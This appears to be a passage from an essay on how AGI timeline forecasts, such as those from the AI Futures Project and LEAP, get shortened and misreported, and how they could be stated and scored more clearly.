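These were figures about the present, and people may expect more uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included predictions in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told some of their 2,309 UK participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the people who produced it. But they cite another study in which people who saw a range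 for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. All of these forecasts covered much shorter periods than AGI forecasts do.

The same experiments suggest that people may barely notice how wide a range is. Those who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 considered the prediction no less certain than those who saw only 591. Van der Bles and colleagues found no significant difference in how uncertain a number seemed when its range was four times as wide. In August 2026 Lifland's range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and many readers might remember only the 2030 median. Spelling out both ends might help, as in "a one-in-ten chance by June 2027 and a one-in-ten chance that it takes until after October 2070", but nobody seems to have tested this.

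### Medians, modes and conditions

Many reporters won't know the difference between a median and a mode, so forecasters could state both in plain words. Kokotajlo's forecast with a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030 could read "even odds by 2030, with 2028 the most likely single year". This takes only a few more words than either date alone, and it would let a reporter compare median with median and mode with mode when the forecast changes.

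Conditions are harder to state, partly because forecasters don't always know which ones they are assuming. In August 2026, AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some authors had assumed no slowdown. Since then, the group has assumed no slowdown.

A condition is probably safest at the beginning of the sentence, as in "If nobody slows AI down, there are even odds by 2030." In November the group put its condition in parentheses after the year, where it is easy to cut.

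### What the AI Futures Project changed

The group has tried several of these remedies. On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". This didn't prevent newspapers from mistakenly reporting a delay to 2034 about two months later. The group has since edited at least one link in the paragraph, so the wording may also have changed. The paragraph still doesn't give a year for the medians, which a reporter would need to compare the old forecast with a new one.

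After the January articles, the group also changed its model's website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first instead of Lifland's. This probably works better than the explanatory note already on the page, because it also helps people who skip notes. But a visitor could still mistake Kokotajlo's dates for the whole group's.

The group's third change was to publish regular updates, in April, August and November 2026, along with a history of its forecasts back to 2018. In the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a new date for the Automated Coder and defined the term in the next sentence.

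Lifland and colleagues were less careful with titles. They called their November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. "Looks like" is a hedge, but the title omits the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They said they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent. Still, the argument over their first title had happened a year earlier, and, as university press releases show, exaggeration at the source often reaches the news.

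Later coverage was mixed. In spring 2026, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) named the milestone and gave Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians separately, which would have prevented two of the January mistakes. An AI-generated article about the same update, Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, had AGI in the headline but reported the change for the Automated Coder. The headline was still true, because the AGI medians had moved by about the same amount. But the article used the phrase "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median" as the milestone's name.

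In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034. The median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and the correct dates had been online for more than eight months.

The next month, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accurately reported that the group gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI matching or exceeding top experts by the end of 2027. The next sentence begins, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." That summary drops the probability, whose low end is well below even odds, and replaces the milestone with a harder one.

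The four articles show that a correction doesn't reach everyone, and that even a writer who has just given the full forecast may shorten it badly. They are too few to show whether coverage improved overall.

### Scoring forecasts in public

A fully stated forecast can also be scored, which gives readers a better reason than fame to trust a forecaster. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, but calls for a more precise milestone and for predictions about what should happen before then. People could check those earlier predictions without waiting for AGI.

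Epoch AI reviewed what 421 people had forecast for the end of 2025.

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

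An undated number may have contributed to the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion for late 2024, but the OpenAI part was from August. Epoch AI calculates that applying the fastest growth many people assumed to a current figure would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion, so the old number explains only a small part of the error.

Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland suggests that their accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" indicate that AI is roughly on track for that date. But the forecasters who expected it after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so the scores don't favor either group's date.

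*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but it reached 94% by September. The largest error came from the 2024 AI Impacts survey, whose results were still unavailable in May 2026. The median researcher thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

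Todd suggests expecting anything company leaders predict for the next six months to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's October estimate for AGI by the same factor would turn two to three years into two to nine. That goes well beyond what Todd tested, and a leader's record of predicting revenue or coding progress may not carry over to AGI.

A long scenario is harder to score than a single forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the scenario predicted. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.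 Each could choose a measure that made the scenario look better or worse, so forecasters have good reason to announce their scoring method in advance.

### The case for a vivid year

These qualifications could make a forecast so dull that nobody repeats it. On AXRP, Lifland argues that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that more people finish it. A vice president read *AI 2027*, but probably would not have read a table of percentiles. In the foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and that concrete ones let people check years later who was right.

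Although *AI 2027* drew attention, the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem hardly rose in the year it came out. AI Futures Project calls its forecast of public concern its biggest error, but notes that AI does seem to be on more people's minds and that the survey question may be a poor measure. *AI 2027* has two endings partly because its authors feared that one would make them look too confident, but Inc's headline reported only the ending in which humanity dies.

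A stronger argument for a vivid year is that caution can hide a real warning. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Budescu's concern that the IPCC's message "would be diluted" because readers underestimate how likely the panel considers some events. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* recommends that the IPCC routinely report what is "more likely than not", a standard courts use, so that important findings aren't held back until they are nearly certain. If AI forecasters had widened their ranges only toward later dates, Todd's results would have been worse.

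But these are arguments for stating an early possibility clearly, and a forecaster can do that and still give the probability. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027. That forecast is short and alarming, and it wouldn't be wrong just because no Automated Coder existed by then.

### Rewriting LEAP's 2050

LEAP's forecast probably needs a good short form the most, because "AGI by 2050" leaves out a condition that changes its meaning. The forecast could appear in three lengths.

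| Form | Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | If AGI comes this century, experts see even odds by 2050 | The 80% chance that the condition holds, the definition, the range, the date of the survey, and the fact that the experts forecast a vote |
| Sentence | "In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, even odds that they would agree by 2050." | The definition and the range |
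| Briefing line | "AGI here means commercially available AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Chance that most of the LEAP panel agrees before 2100 that it exists: 80%. If they do: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065. Median expert answers, April to May 2026." | How much the experts disagreed, and the rule that AI must do at least 90% of each occupation's non-physical tasks |

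The sentence is the best version to give journalists. It is too long for a headline, but it gives headline writers the information they need to avoid the worst mistake. The briefing line suits officials, who may have to compare the forecast with others that define AGI differently.

The headline is still wrong if someone cuts the first five words, leaving "experts see even odds by 2050". "Experts see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" has no condition to cut, but the 40% comes from multiplying two medians, and the typical expert may not believe it. The Forecasting Research Institute has each expert's answers to both questions, so it could solve this problem by estimating each expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 and publishing the median.
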